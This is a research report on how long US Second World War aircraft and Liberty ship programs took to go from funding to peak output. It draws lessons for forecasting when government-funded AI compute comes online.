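# How long wartime production programs took from funding to peak output, and what this implies for state-funded AI compute

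## What is being measured, and from which date to which?

During the Second World War, governments turned whole industries over to making weapons, and the largest of these efforts was American. Between January 1940 and August 1945, factories in the United States and some American-financed plants in Canada built 299,230 military airplanes, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the statistical record that the Army Air Forces compiled at the end of the war. Monthly output rose from 450 planes in May 1940, when President Franklin Roosevelt called for a vast expansion, to 9,086 in March 1944. Most of the planes came years after the money, and the time between two such dates is called a lag.

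Lags of this kind matter for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train and run AI models on accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic involved. Installed compute is the stock of working accelerators at a given date, often stated as the electric power they can draw, in gigawatts. State-funded compute is the part that a government pays for. Forecasters commonly treat installed compute as an input to AI progress because more of it allows larger training runs and more experiments. A forecaster who counts a government program from the day the legislature approves the money will date its effects too early by the whole lag. AI changes a great deal in a year, so an error of two or three years could spoil the forecast.

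The lag for a wartime program depends on which two dates it is measured between.

### The chain of dates

A program starts with a request. According to *Rearming Begins*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history, in the late 1930s the War Department drew up a plan, the President adopted it and sent it to Congress, and Congress then had to authorize the program and pass an appropriation, the law that provides the money. Next an agency signs contracts, which turns appropriated money into obligations. If existing plants are too small, a builder breaks ground on a new one. The first delivery occurs when the buyer accepts the first finished unit, and quantity production begins when units leave the plant in a steady stream. Output later reaches its peak month.

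An invented program to build trucks in a new plant shows how much the choice of dates matters.

| Event | Month |
| --- | --- |
| Government requests the money | 0 |
| Appropriation becomes law | 6 |
| Agency signs the main contract | 9 |
| Builder breaks ground | 12 |
| Buyer accepts the first truck | 24 |
| Plant reaches quantity production | 30 |
| Output peaks | 42 |

A builder who counts from groundbreaking to the first truck gets 12 months, while the official who wrote the request counts from that request and gets 24. Changing the end date can also double the figure, since the first delivery comes 18 months after the appropriation and peak output comes 36 months after it. For the same plant working at the same speed, the longest correct answer, 42 months from request to peak, is 3.5 times the shortest.

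In real programs, each step can be spread over several dates. Congress funded the 50,000 planes in stages. The first money came in June 1940, but the Army and Navy had funds or authority for the whole number only by July 1941, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history of the air arm. Measuring the lag from the first stage of funding instead of the last makes it thirteen months longer.

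The start could also be dated earlier. *Rearming Begins* places the effective beginning of American rearmament at a White House meeting on 14 November 1938, eighteen months before the call for 50,000 planes. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, a $300 million program for 3,251 planes followed in 1939, and the air arm had barely begun it when Germany invaded Poland that September. Counting design work would move the start back further. The same history estimates that a weapon rarely took less than three years to go from conception to tactical use, and often took five or more. Every type of plane the air arm fought with was in production or under development before Pearl Harbor. A lag measured from 1940 therefore leaves out most of the design work, which makes it a fair comparison for a government ordering accelerators already on the market but a poor one for a government that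 wants a new chip.

The funding decision, when a government commits money to a program, is the most useful starting point for a forecaster because it is public and has a definite date. In this report, "funding decision" means the day the appropriation became law, unless another date is given beside it.

For the end date, the peak month is a safer marker than the start of "quantity production", which has no agreed threshold. But output can peak because the buyer needs no more. The Army Air Forces (1945) report in the preface to their statistical digest that a study of the bomb tonnage dropped in 1943 found planned production would far exceed likely use. Planners cut it, saving several billion dollars. If such a cut stops a ramp while factories could still have produced more, the peak is demand-limited, and its date is a poor guide to how long the factories needed to reach their limit.

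### Why appropriations are a poor guide to production

An appropriation lets an agency incur obligations and make expenditures, according to *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004), the manual of GAO, Congress's audit office. Obligations are actions, such as signing a contract, that commit the government to pay, and expenditures are the payments themselves. The obligation ordinarily comes first, so the same dollar can be recorded as voted in one year, under contract in the next, and paid in a third.

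Appropriations, obligations and payments can diverge widely in wartime, as Irving B. Holley Jr., the historian of the Army's aircraft buying, explained in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *AAF budget execution during WWII*. An agency may spend an appropriation in the year Congress votes it, in later years or never. It pays contractors over many months of deliveries, and it may recover some of the money through renegotiation or cancel the contract. On 30 June 1945 the Army Air Forces had $15.33 billion of signed contracts still unpaid. By November the figure was about $5 billion, and much of the drop came from cancellations. Holley thought obligations were often a far better guide to current production than a year's appropriation or payments.

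From fiscal 1940 to fiscal 1942, the air arm's appropriations grew 124-fold, from $186.6 million to $23.05 billion, and its expenditures grew 23.6-fold, from $108.2 million to $2.55 billion. These figures come from the air arm's own table, reproduced in the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Summaries for 1945-2005* (2011). Acquisition Talk correctly reports the 124-fold growth in budget authority but mislabels the 23-fold growth in expenditures as growth in obligations. Contracts ran well ahead of payments. By the end of October 1940 the Air Corps, as the air arm was then called, had signed contracts for planes for which Congress had provided almost $2.5 billion, but it paid out only $0.6 billion in all of fiscal 1941.

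The table below shows funding alongside the number of airplanes. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1942 ended on 30 June 1942.

| Fiscal year | Appropriated, $ billion | Paid out, $ billion | Military airplanes accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 2,200 (January to June only) |
| 1941 | 2.17 | 0.61 | 11,100 |
| 1942 | 23.05 | 2.55 | 32,700 |
| 1943 | 11.32 | 9.39 | 64,200 |
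| 1944 | 23.66 | 13.09 | 99,900 |
| 1945 | 1.61 | 11.36 | 81,600 |

The money column covers the air arm's direct funds for aircraft, fuel and similar items. It leaves out foreign aid funds, under which obligations came to nearly $2.5 billion in 1942 alone, by Holley's account. The airplane column includes planes for the Navy and for allies, so dividing one column by the other would not give a valid price per plane. The columns do show the timing clearly enough. In fiscal 1943 appropriations fell by half while deliveries nearly doubled. In fiscal 1945 appropriations fell by 93 percent and payments by 13 percent. By June 1942 the air arm had paid out about 13 percent of the money Congress had voted it over three years, and monthly deliveries were less than seven times their level of June 1940, although the budget had risen 124-fold.

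Obligations are also an imperfect starting date, because some work may have begun before the contracts were signed. Acquisition Talk suggests, without giving figures, that manufacturers' spending before Pearl Harbor may have kept pace with government contracts or even outpaced them.

### The American dates, 1940 to 1942

On 16 May 1940, as German armies advanced through western Europe, Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. The country had built roughly that many since the Wright brothers' first flight, and no responsible officer in the War Department had proposed anything like it. The call was a request and provided no funding.

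The money followed over the summer, starting with the War Department appropriation act of 13 June (U.S. Congress, 1940). Time's *Defense Week Politics v Progress* reported that when legislators were finishing a further $5.1 billion defense bill, they had voted $10.2 billion for defense since May, and most of the 25,674 Army and Navy planes they had funded had not yet been ordered. An act of 9 September brought the sum appropriated or authorized for Air Corps planes since June to almost $2.5 billion, enough for 18,641 planes. The Air Corps had awarded the contracts by 30 October, about seven weeks later, which was quick compared with the years that followed.

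By July 1940 the British already had 8,275 planes on order in the United States, so foreign customers had begun paying for the expansion before Congress did. A lag counted from that summer's appropriations is therefore shorter than it would be for an industry without such orders.

But Britain was running out of money. Roosevelt could not send it munitions without payment (Gropman, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, 1996) until he signed the Lend-Lease Act on 11 March 1941. The Act let the President supply munitions to any country whose defense he judged vital to that of the United States, so American appropriations could now pay for allied orders as well.

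Counting the lag from Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, which people often treat as the start of American mobilization, leaves out the eighteen months of contracts, construction and tooling that followed the first appropriation. Factories already delivered 2,464 military planes in December 1941, more than five times the number in May 1940.

In his State of the Union address of 6 January 1942, Roosevelt set goals of 60,000 planes and 45,000 tanks for 1942, and 125,000 planes and 75,000 tanks for 1943. Factories delivered 47,675 planes in 1942 and 85,433 in 1943. The goals are evidence of what the government wanted, but they are a poor substitute for production figures.

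### Flow and stock

A stock is a quantity at a moment, such as planes in service, and a flow is a rate, such as planes delivered per month. One program that Roosevelt endorsed on 18 June 1940 set a stock target of 28,000 more aircraft and a flow target of capacity to build 18,000 a year for the Army, both by 1 April 1942.

Deliveries add to a stock, while losses, wear and transfers reduce it, so deliveries and stock can differ widely at the same date. In March 1941 factories delivered 1,133 military planes. At the end of that month the Army owned 4,975 planes, over half of them trainers. Its main striking force had 543 combat planes, of which 38 counted as first-line aircraft fit for combat. Much of the output did not go to the Army, and an agreement of July 1940 had assigned the British 14,375 of the 33,467 planes due by April 1942.

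Army leaders cared more about the flow. General George Marshall, the Chief of Staff, argued late in 1940 that the need was for productive capacity, because planes built long before a war would pile up and become obsolete. For AI the stock usually matters more, because a developer can use every installed, working accelerator, whenever it arrived. The stock also keeps growing after the flow peaks. If deliveries of accelerators fall from 10,000 a month to 8,000 while 1,000 a month wear out, installed compute still grows by 7,000 a month. For many questions about compute, the date when the stock reaches a stated size is therefore a better measure than the month when production peaks.

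The unit of measurement also matters. As heavy bombers made up a larger share of American aircraft production, pounds of airframe became a more accurate measure of progress than the number of planes. Counting accelerators also becomes less accurate when newer chips do more work than older ones.

### Two curves

A ramp is the rise in the rate of production from its starting level to its peak. Many ramps roughly follow an S-curve. Output rises slowly while firms build plants, order machine tools and train workers, then quickly once many assembly lines are running, and it levels off when labor, materials or orders run short. Monthly deliveries of American aircraft rose by an average of about 100 planes each month from May 1940 to December 1941, about 260 each month over the next two years, and about 100 each month in the last quarter before the peak.

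A learning curve shows how the labor or time needed per unit falls as the total number of units built grows. If each doubling of that total cuts labor by a fifth, a plant that needs 1,000 hours for its hundredth truck will need 800 for its two-hundredth and 640 for its four-hundredth. The gains come fast at first because early doublings take few trucks, and a plant that stands idle for a year makes no progress along the curve. Learning makes output rise faster, since the same workforce builds more each month, but output can also follow an S-curve without any learning if firms open one plant after another until they run out of workers.

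## How long did US aircraft take to reach peak output?

American factories delivered 9,113 military planes in March 1944, the peak month of the war, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the air arm's official history. That was 46 months after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes on 16 May 1940. (The Army Air Forces' statistical digest gives a slightly lower figure.)

Counting from the funding decision barely changes the lag, because the first appropriation act became law four weeks after the call. Counting from Pearl Harbor shortens the lag to 27 months. The table below also gives the time to three earlier points in the ramp-up, since a buyer may care more about when most of the capacity is working than about the peak.

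| Months counted from | December 1941 (27% of peak) | December 1942 (59%) | December 1943 (96%) | March 1944 (peak) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roosevelt's call, 16 May 1940 | 19 | 31 | 43 | 46 |
| First appropriation act, 13 June 1940 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 45 |
| Further funding act, 9 September 1940 | 15 | 27 | 39 | 42 |
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 27 |
| Appropriation of 30 January 1942 | – | 11 | 23 | 26 |

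The 26 months in the last row start on 30 January 1942, when Congress appropriated $12.5 billion for 33,000 planes, the largest sum it had ever voted for military equipment, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II. This money and later appropriations must have paid for most of the planes the government accepted in March 1944, because factories had already delivered more than 50,000 planes by the late summer of 1942. But many of the plants that built those later planes dated from the programs of 1940 and 1941. So 45 months is the better guide for a government that starts with a small industry, and 26 months for one that places a much larger order with an industry it has been expanding for a year and a half.

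US aircraft production reached its peak in 45 months partly because British and French orders had given it a head start. The official history estimates in *Expansion of Aircraft Production* that this head start saved as much as a year.

Observers at the time could not easily tell how close aircraft production was to its peak. In early 1943, Time reported that production showed signs of leveling off, after factories made 5,500 military planes in February. But monthly output rose by two-thirds over the next thirteen months.

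### The contract stall of 1940

In the summer of 1940, Congress voted money much faster than the War Department could sign contracts. In August, seven weeks after Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes, contracts covered only 33 of them, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The government ordered 343 combat planes in the hundred days to 20 August, roughly the time since Roosevelt's call. The Air Corps's negotiators had been ready since 15 June, but the manufacturers would not sign.

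The quarrel was partly about profits. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934, as amended in 1939, limited profits on aircraft contracts to 12 percent of cost, and on 28 June 1940 Congress lowered the limit to 8 percent. Manufacturers objected that they could not estimate their costs, because wages and material prices were likely to rise and they had never mass-produced the models they were about to build. A cap would limit their gains if costs were low without protecting them from losses if costs were high.

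The other part was about taxes. A company that builds a factory deducts the cost from its taxable income over a number of years, and the manufacturers said that existing law would spread the deductions over sixteen to twenty. The United States was not at war, and nobody knew how long the orders would last. A firm that built a $10 million plant with a twenty-year write-off could deduct $0.5 million a year. If the emergency ended after three years, it would have deducted $1.5 million and would own a large factory with no orders. With a five-year write-off, it would have deducted $6 million.

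Many people thought the industry was on strike against the government. The armed services and the National Defense Advisory Commission, the civilian agency organizing production, sympathized with the manufacturers. In early October Congress, persuaded in part by the administration, replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and allowed the five-year write-off. The Air Corps awarded the outstanding contracts by the end of that month.

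The stall therefore lasted a little over three months, but it probably delayed production by less than that. At the end of July the major manufacturers agreed to start expanding while negotiations continued. On 15 August the War Department authorized them to buy tools, fixtures and materials before signing contracts, and these items cost more than the new buildings. The factories also had British orders to fill, and some firms had so much profitable British work that they were in no hurry for American contracts even after the law changed.

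### New plants and expanded ones

New factories took longer to arrange. General Henry Arnold, the chief of the Air Corps, recommended new government-built bomber plants early in September 1940, and Roosevelt approved a plan for two on 16 November. A December study found that two plants could not build the planned number of bombers, so the number of plants grew to four, at Omaha, Tulsa, Kansas City and Fort Worth. The companies signed the construction contracts in February and March 1941, nine to ten months after Roosevelt's call.

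When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-plane plants authorized after June 1940 had delivered a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. In December 1942, almost two years after the contracts for the four bomber plants, Arnold told his staff that the plants were running at 20 percent of capacity or less. They reached full operation in late 1943.

The official history gives average times for several kinds of project.

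| Project | Average months to full operation |
| --- | --- |
| New assembly plant | 31 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Expansion of a plant already in production | 21 |
| Switch of a working plant to a different plane | 28 |

A new assembly plant took 31 months from the start of construction to reach full operation, with the first acceptable plane coming after 18 months. In October 1940 the Air Corps had thought that building a new assembly plant might take as long as 20 months, which was about right for the first plane but 11 months too short for full operation. The experts also wrongly expected engine plants to take longer than assembly plants. Switching a plant to a different plane took 28 months, but that figure overstates the lost production because the plant usually kept making the old model, in falling numbers, while workers prepared for the new one.

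These averages roughly match the timeline of the program as a whole. The bomber-plant contracts came nine or ten months after Roosevelt's call. Adding 31 months for building and ramping up gives a total of 40 or 41 months, which ends in September or October 1943. That agrees with the late-1943 date for the four bomber plants and is a few months before the national peak.

Until then the older plants built most of the planes. In the summer of 1940 the industry already had room to build about 15,000 planes a year, nearly three times the rate of that May, so the first tripling of output required workers, tools and orders more than new buildings. Firms also enlarged their existing plants. Floor space for building airframes (planes without their engines) grew from 9.6 million square feet at the start of 1940 to 17.9 million a year later. Much of the planned expansion was complete by Pearl Harbor,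 and the enlarged plants provided most of the output through 1942. The industry thus reached an annual rate of 29,000 planes, 27 percent of the eventual peak, before any of the new combat-plane plants had contributed.

The new plants contributed much more later. Airframe floor space reached 77.5 million square feet in January 1943 and 110.4 million that December. But twelve large prewar plants, after major expansions, built more than half of the airframe weight produced from 1940 to 1944, while the new assembly plants built a little over 35 percent.

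### Willow Run

The best-known new plant was Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan. In January 1941, Henry Ford and his manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated Aircraft in California to see how it built the B-24, a four-engine bomber. The goal had been one plane a day. After a night's work, Sorensen forecast that a $200 million factory with 100,000 workers could finish one every hour, according to Don Sherman in the Belleville Area Independent. In March, the government gave Ford a $3.4 million contract, and 300 men began clearing trees from the site.

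| Event at Willow Run | Date | Months since the first contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contract and site clearing | March 1941 | 0 |
| Parts of the plant begin production | September 1941 | 6 |
| Formal dedication | October 1941 | 7 |
| First B-24s delivered | September 1942 | 18 |
| Peak month, 428 B-24s | August 1944 | 41 |

A longer version of the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives the dates for early production and the dedication, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives the delivery and peak dates. Willow Run was making parts in the autumn of 1941, so a newspaper reader could fairly have concluded that it was in production, but the first complete bomber was still a year away.

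The first delivery came after 18 months, the average for a new assembly plant. Output then rose slowly. By the end of 1943 Ford had delivered about 1,315 complete B-24s, an average of 82 a month over sixteen months, against a planned 200 a month. In September 1943 the Army Air Forces' Materiel Command had so little faith in the schedule that it suggested the government take over the plant's management. Ford delivered 5,476 bombers in 1944 and the first half of 1945, four-fifths of its total.

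Ford's executives blamed changes to the design, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Their methods depended on a fixed design, and each modification required slow, costly changes to the assembly line. This explanation did not impress Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war production. The official historians thought many of the difficulties were beyond Ford's control, but noted that Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought.

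The project also grew after the first contract. Ford was originally supposed to supply 100 "knock-down" kits a month, sets of B-24 parts for other companies to assemble. In the spring of 1941 the government raised this to 150 kits and 200 complete planes a month and tripled the size of the planned plant. The 41-month lag from the first contract is therefore for a larger project than that contract originally covered.

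The peak month is somewhat uncertain. The museum reports 453 planes in April 1944, more than the official maximum of 428 in August, and a separate page, The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*, dates the rate of one plane every 63 minutes to March. The museum's April figure may include kits, as its running total does. It counts 6,000 planes by September 1944 and 2,685 afterward, which add up to 8,685, the total for complete bombers and kits together. If April was the peak, the lag from the first contract was 37 months.

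### Existing designs and new ones

Willow Run had the advantage of building a bomber that was already flying. The lag was often much longer for planes that existed only on paper in 1940. *The Production Record* dates the main steps for twelve combat planes, from the start of design to acceptance of the 500th plane, when quantity production was presumably well under way. The dates come partly from *Problems of Accelerating Aircraft Production During World War II* (1946), a study by Tom Lilley and colleagues at Harvard. In the table below, B stands for bomber, P for pursuit plane (fighter), and A for attack plane. The last column shows the time elapsed since Roosevelt's call in May 1940.

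| Plane | Design began | First production plane | 500th accepted | Months from call to 500th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-17 | August 1934 | 1939 | April 1942 | 23 |
| P-39 | June 1936 | September 1940 | October 1941 | 17 |
| A-20 | 1937 | 1938 or 1939 | May 1941 or earlier | 12 or less |
| P-40 | March 1937 | May 1940 | November 1940 | 6 |
| P-38 | June 1937 | September 1940 | April 1942 | 23 |
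| B-25 | February 1938 | February 1941 | April 1942 | 23 |
| B-24 | September 1938 | June 1941 | June 1942 | 25 |
| B-26 | June 1939 | February 1941 | July 1942 | 26 |
| P-51 | May 1940 | August 1941 | May 1942 | 24 |
| B-29 | June 1940 | July 1943 | July 1944 | 50 |
| P-47 | July 1940 | December 1941 | December 1942 | 31 |
| A-26 | January 1941 | September 1943 | November 1944 | 54 |

All eight designs begun before 1940 reached their 500th plane within 26 months of the call. The P-40, whose first production plane appeared in the same month as the call, took only six months. The four designs begun in May 1940 or later took 24 to 54 months, and the two slowest, the B-29 and the A-26, reached 500 only after the whole program had peaked.

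Most of the variation came before series production began. The time from the first production plane to the 500th ranged from 6 to 19 months, with a median of about a year, excluding the B-17 and A-20, whose dates are too rough. The B-29, one of the largest and most difficult planes of the war, took 12 months, the same as the P-47 fighter. By contrast, the P-51 took 15 months from the start of design to the first production plane, the B-29 took 37 and the P-39 took 51.

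The B-17 took the longest, at nearly eight years from design to 500th plane, because the government had never ordered more than 25 at a time until June 1940, not because of engineering. Excluding the B-17, the six planes begun before 1939 averaged about four and a quarter years, and the five begun later averaged about three. The official historians attribute this 15-month gain to the change from peacetime to emergency procedures. The size of the gain is uncertain because each group is small and mixes fighters with heavy bombers. One of the later planes, the A-26 twin-engine attack plane, still took almost four years.

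### Counting pounds instead of planes

Trainers fell from 48 percent of the military planes delivered in 1941 to 8 percent in 1944. The average plane's weight rose from less than 3,500 pounds at the beginning of 1941 to almost 11,000 at the end of 1944. Counting planes therefore overstates early output relative to later output.

| Year | Planes, % of 1944 | Airframe weight, % of 1944 | Heavy bombers, % of 1944 |
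| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1941 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 1942 | 50 | 29 | 16 |
| 1943 | 89 | 69 | 59 |
| 1944 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The number of aircraft produced during 1942 averaged half its 1944 level. Linear interpolation between the annual figures shows output by airframe weight reaching half its 1944 level at about the start of 1943, and heavy bomber output doing so in the spring of 1943. The bombers the air arm wanted therefore reached that level most of a year later than aircraft as a whole.

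Measuring output by airframe weight instead of number of planes may also change the date of the peak. The number of planes rose only 12 percent from 1943 to 1944, while their total airframe weight rose 45 percent. Monthly acceptances rose from about 4 million pounds in early 1941 to about 100 million in 1944, according to *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944), a Labor Department bulletin. The number of planes fell after March 1944, but their average weight kept rising, so output by weight may have peaked somewhat later. Aircraft engine output did peak later, in August 1944, 51 months after Roosevelt's call.

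Neither measure counts planes that were ready to fight. Before Pearl Harbor, the Air Corps had spent its money on complete planes and bought too few spare parts. In May 1941 one fighter group reported that 30 percent of its planes were out of commission because it lacked parts, and by that summer the Air Corps was taking parts from about a fifth of its newly delivered planes. Later in the war, many finished planes went from the factory to a modification center, where workers added guns, armor, radios or fuel tanks before the planes went overseas. This could take many hundreds of hours of labor for a heavy bomber. The Army accepted these planes before they were modified, so they were counted as accepted before combat units could use them.

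### Was March 1944 the limit of what the factories could do?

US factories could probably have built more aircraft than they did at the peak. By the end of 1943 the country had more munitions plants than it needed, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Few companies were running at full capacity, machine tools were in surplus, and during 1944 the government cut its aircraft programs. Ford was preparing to build 650 bombers a month at Willow Run when the government sharply reduced its order for B-24s. The war's focus was moving toward Japan, and the Army wanted B-29s, which other companies built.

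After Pearl Harbor the government contracted for six more very large assembly plants. If construction started in early 1942 and the plants took the average 31 months to reach full operation, they would have done so around September 1944, half a year after national aircraft output peaked.

The employment figures fit this account but are weaker evidence for it, since rising productivity could have led companies to let workers go even if orders had not fallen. Airframe plants employed 936,000 people in November 1943 and 769,000 the following August. Levenson found that output kept rising as employment fell, because each worker produced much more. The airframe weight accepted per employee each month rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 49 in March 1943 and 96 in May 1944.

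On balance, the March 1944 peak looks limited by demand. There is some evidence that supply was the limit, since growth had slowed sharply by the winter of 1943–44 and deliveries were usually behind schedule. But the official historians traced the late deliveries to poor management and to shortages of labor and materials, and they thought the country could have produced more munitions in 1944 if the armed forces had required them. If demand was the limit, the 46 months measure how long the United States took to build as many planes as it wanted, and a buyer with no upper limit on its demand would have seen a later and higher peak.

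### Forecasts made at the time

Some officials predicted the ramp rather well. In the spring of 1940 William Knudsen, the General Motors president who had taken charge of production at the National Defense Advisory Commission, warned that 50,000 planes would take two and a half years. Factories delivered about 43,800 military planes between July 1940 and June 1942 and passed 50,000 in about August 1942, some 27 months after Roosevelt's call and three months sooner than Knudsen had predicted. However, the total includes many trainers and the planes that went to the British.

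In one week in August 1941, the air staff wrote a plan for a war against Germany and Japan. They predicted that a bombing offensive against Germany could reach full power in April 1944, which was about right according to the official history. A year later Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, told Roosevelt to expect about 48,000 planes in 1942 and 92,000 in 1943, well below the President's goals. The forecast for 1942 was almost exact, and the one for 1943 was about 7 percent too high.

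The near-term schedule of July 1940 did much worse. American and British officials agreed on a tentative objective of 12,899 military planes in the nine months to 1 April 1941, but factories delivered 6,933, or 54 percent. The contract stall fell within that period, and most of the plant expansion could not yet have had any effect.

During the Korean War, Frederick Rentschler, the chairman of the engine maker United Aircraft, described to Time a rule of thumb that aircraft engineers had for this sort of increase in production, the "rule of three". According to Time's *Mr. Horsepower*, once all-out production begins, the monthly rate can at most triple in the first year and reach seven times its starting level in the second. Manpower and materials become the sole limits only after the third year.

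Starting from 450 planes in May 1940, the rule allows 1,350 a month after one year and 3,150 after two. Factories delivered 1,133 planes in March 1941, and in June 1942 they delivered a little less than seven times as many as in June 1940. These figures fit the rule closely, but they are hardly an independent test, since the industry presumably learned the rule from this experience. The fit also depends on when "all-out production" began. Counted from December 1941, output was 2.2 times its starting level after one year and 3.6 times after two, far below the three and seven times the rule allows, because the starting rate was already more than five times that of May 1940.

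## How long did US ships take?

Merchant shipbuilding expanded later than aircraft production and peaked sooner. American yards' monthly deliveries of cargo capacity reached their wartime peak in December 1943, 34 months after the first appropriation for emergency merchant ships. The same interval for aircraft was 45 months.

Most of this capacity came from one design, the Liberty ship, a plain freighter 441 feet long that could carry about 10,800 tons at 11 knots. The U.S. Maritime Commission, the federal agency in charge of rebuilding the merchant fleet, bought the ships. It measured output in deadweight tons, the weight of cargo, fuel, water and stores that a ship can carry.

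### From the announcement to the first ship

The Liberty program grew out of a British order for 60 simple freighters, placed with American builders in late 1940 as German submarines sank more and more British ships. Existing yards were full, so contractors set up two new ones, according to *Liberty Ships Part 1* (2021) on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. Each new yard had seven slipways (or "ways"), the sloping berths where workers assemble a hull before launching it.

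On 28 December 1940 Roosevelt released $36.5 million from his emergency fund to start a similar American program, according to *Transporting the Goods*, a chapter of an official history of the war program. He announced it on 3 January 1941. In his *Press Conference* (1941), he described about 200 ships costing $300 million to $350 million. He would not say how long a shipyard took to build, but he expected ships "inside of a year" and thought the design would save six to eight months.

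Congress provided for the 200 ships in an act of 6 February 1941 and for another 112 in March, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended October 25 1941* (1941). *Relative Efficiency of Shipyards Building Liberty Ships*, a wartime comparison of the builders, records that the Commission awarded contracts for 312 ships to nine yards in March, April and May.

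The February act let the Commission negotiate contracts without competitive bids and pay a builder's costs plus a fee, which rose for early delivery and fell for late delivery. Admiral Emory Land, the Commission's chairman, told Congress that no company would quote a fixed price while wages and material prices were so uncertain. The terms let the Commission avoid a stall like the one that had held up aircraft contracts the summer before. But a badly run yard still made a profit, and the best Liberty yards had production records two to three times as good as the worst.

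| Event | Date | Months since the first appropriation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roosevelt announces 200 ships | 3 January 1941 | –1 |
| First appropriation becomes law | 6 February 1941 | 0 |
| Commission awards contracts for 312 ships | March to May 1941 | 1 to 3 |
| First Liberty ship launched | 27 September 1941 | 7 |
| First two Liberty ships delivered | December 1941 | 10 |
| Deliveries of all types first pass 1 million tons a month | September 1942 | 19 |
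| Peak month for all types | December 1943 | 34 |

Roosevelt (1941), in *President Franklin D. Roosevelt's "Liberty Fleet Day" Address*, counted the first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, among fourteen ships launched around the country that day. A launched ship still needs weeks of fitting out, and the Commission received its first two Liberty ships between Pearl Harbor and the end of the year, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946). Roosevelt's forecast was right, with less than four weeks to spare. The British ships took about as long. Builders signed those contracts in December 1940 and had completed five ships by the end of 1941.

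### How long a yard took

The ten months from appropriation to first delivery covered building both a yard and a ship, because the two jobs overlapped. The *Patrick Henry* took 244 days from keel laying to delivery, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1943* (1944). It was delivered in December, so its keel was laid in about April 1941, less than three months after the appropriation, when the yard was presumably far from finished. Work on the ships at the two British yards also began before the yards were finished.

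Yards of this kind were also quick to build. Roosevelt, who had put one up on a Massachusetts marsh in 1917, told reporters that the work had mostly consisted of driving piles and adding a shed and some light workshops. By June 1943 the government had financed about $552 million of yards and other shipbuilding facilities, roughly 7 percent of the estimated cost of the ships the Commission had completed by mid-1944.

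New yards took at most 14 to 17 months to go from contract to nearly full output, based on the best evidence, which comes from the expansion of early 1942. The Commission awarded that group of Liberty contracts between January and April 1942, and in June 1943 it had 81 yards of all kinds in "virtually full operation". A new aircraft assembly plant took 31 months on average, even counting only from the start of construction. The comparison is rough because the Commission didn't say what level of output counted as full operation, and some yards remained much slower than others.

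### How long a ship took

Once the yards were working, building times fell very quickly.

| Liberty ships covered | Average days from keel laying to delivery |
| --- | --- |
| First group, December 1941 | 235 |
| June 1942 | 122 |
| July 1942 | 105 |
| November 1942 | 55 |
| June 1943 | a little over 50 |
| December 1943 | 39 |

The averages for December 1941, June 1942 and November 1942 come from the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1942* (1943), and the other three from the Commission's later reports. *Transporting the Goods* gives a much higher average of 355 days for 1941, but that cannot be the time from keel laying to delivery for the American ships, because only 328 days passed between the February appropriation and the end of the year.

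Writers often say that the time to build a Liberty ship fell from about 240 days to about 42. The first figure is roughly the time for the *Patrick Henry*, and the second is the average for ships delivered in the last third of 1943. Both count from keel laying, but by 1943 much of the work came before that. According to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021), workers had assembled about 80 percent of a ship's steel into sections before they laid the keel. An average ship in 1943 took about 85 days from the start of assembly: 35 days of fabrication, 40 on the slipway and 10 for fitting out.

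The shipyards became far more efficient, but by less than the drop in building time suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1945 bulletin *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* compares successive groups of ten ships in the nine yards that each delivered at least 100. From the first group to the tenth, the time from keel laying to delivery fell by three-quarters, from 205 days to 51, while labor per ship fell by half, from 1,067,000 hours to 540,000. Part of the drop in building time came from doing more of the work before laying the keel and from putting more people on each ship at once.

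Build times also varied widely between yards. One yard averaged 41 days over 351 ships, while another averaged 208 days over the 11 it built before switching to other types. The Bureau thought experience was among the most important reasons, but not enough by itself. The most efficient yards also had room to lay out their workshops beside the slipways and cranes that could lift 80 tons instead of the usual 20, and they welded their ships throughout, which was faster than riveting.

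Time on the slipway mattered most for the program as a whole, because a yard cannot lay the next keel until it launches the ship already there. In 1941 planners first expected each slipway to produce two ships a year, then raised that to 3.5. Early in 1942 they set a target of 60 days on the slipway, which allowed six ships a year. By the middle of 1943 Oregon Shipbuilding, the fastest yard, was launching a ship from each slipway about every 17 days.

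### The four-day ship

In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* 4 days and 15 hours after laying its keel, and delivered it three days later. This is the program's best-known build time. Maritime Reporter (2014) calls the ship a publicity stunt, and the record supports that description, since the average Liberty ship delivered that month had taken 55 days.

The yard managed it by prefabricating far more of the ship than usual and concentrating a huge amount of labor and equipment on one hull. The recorded time began at keel laying, so it excluded the preparation. The yard could not have done the same for every ship, because it would have needed to make the sections just as fast and had a limited number of workers. The Commission wrote that some yards had delivered ships in two weeks or less to illustrate what prefabrication could do, and that it was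 prouder of the overall reduction in building time.

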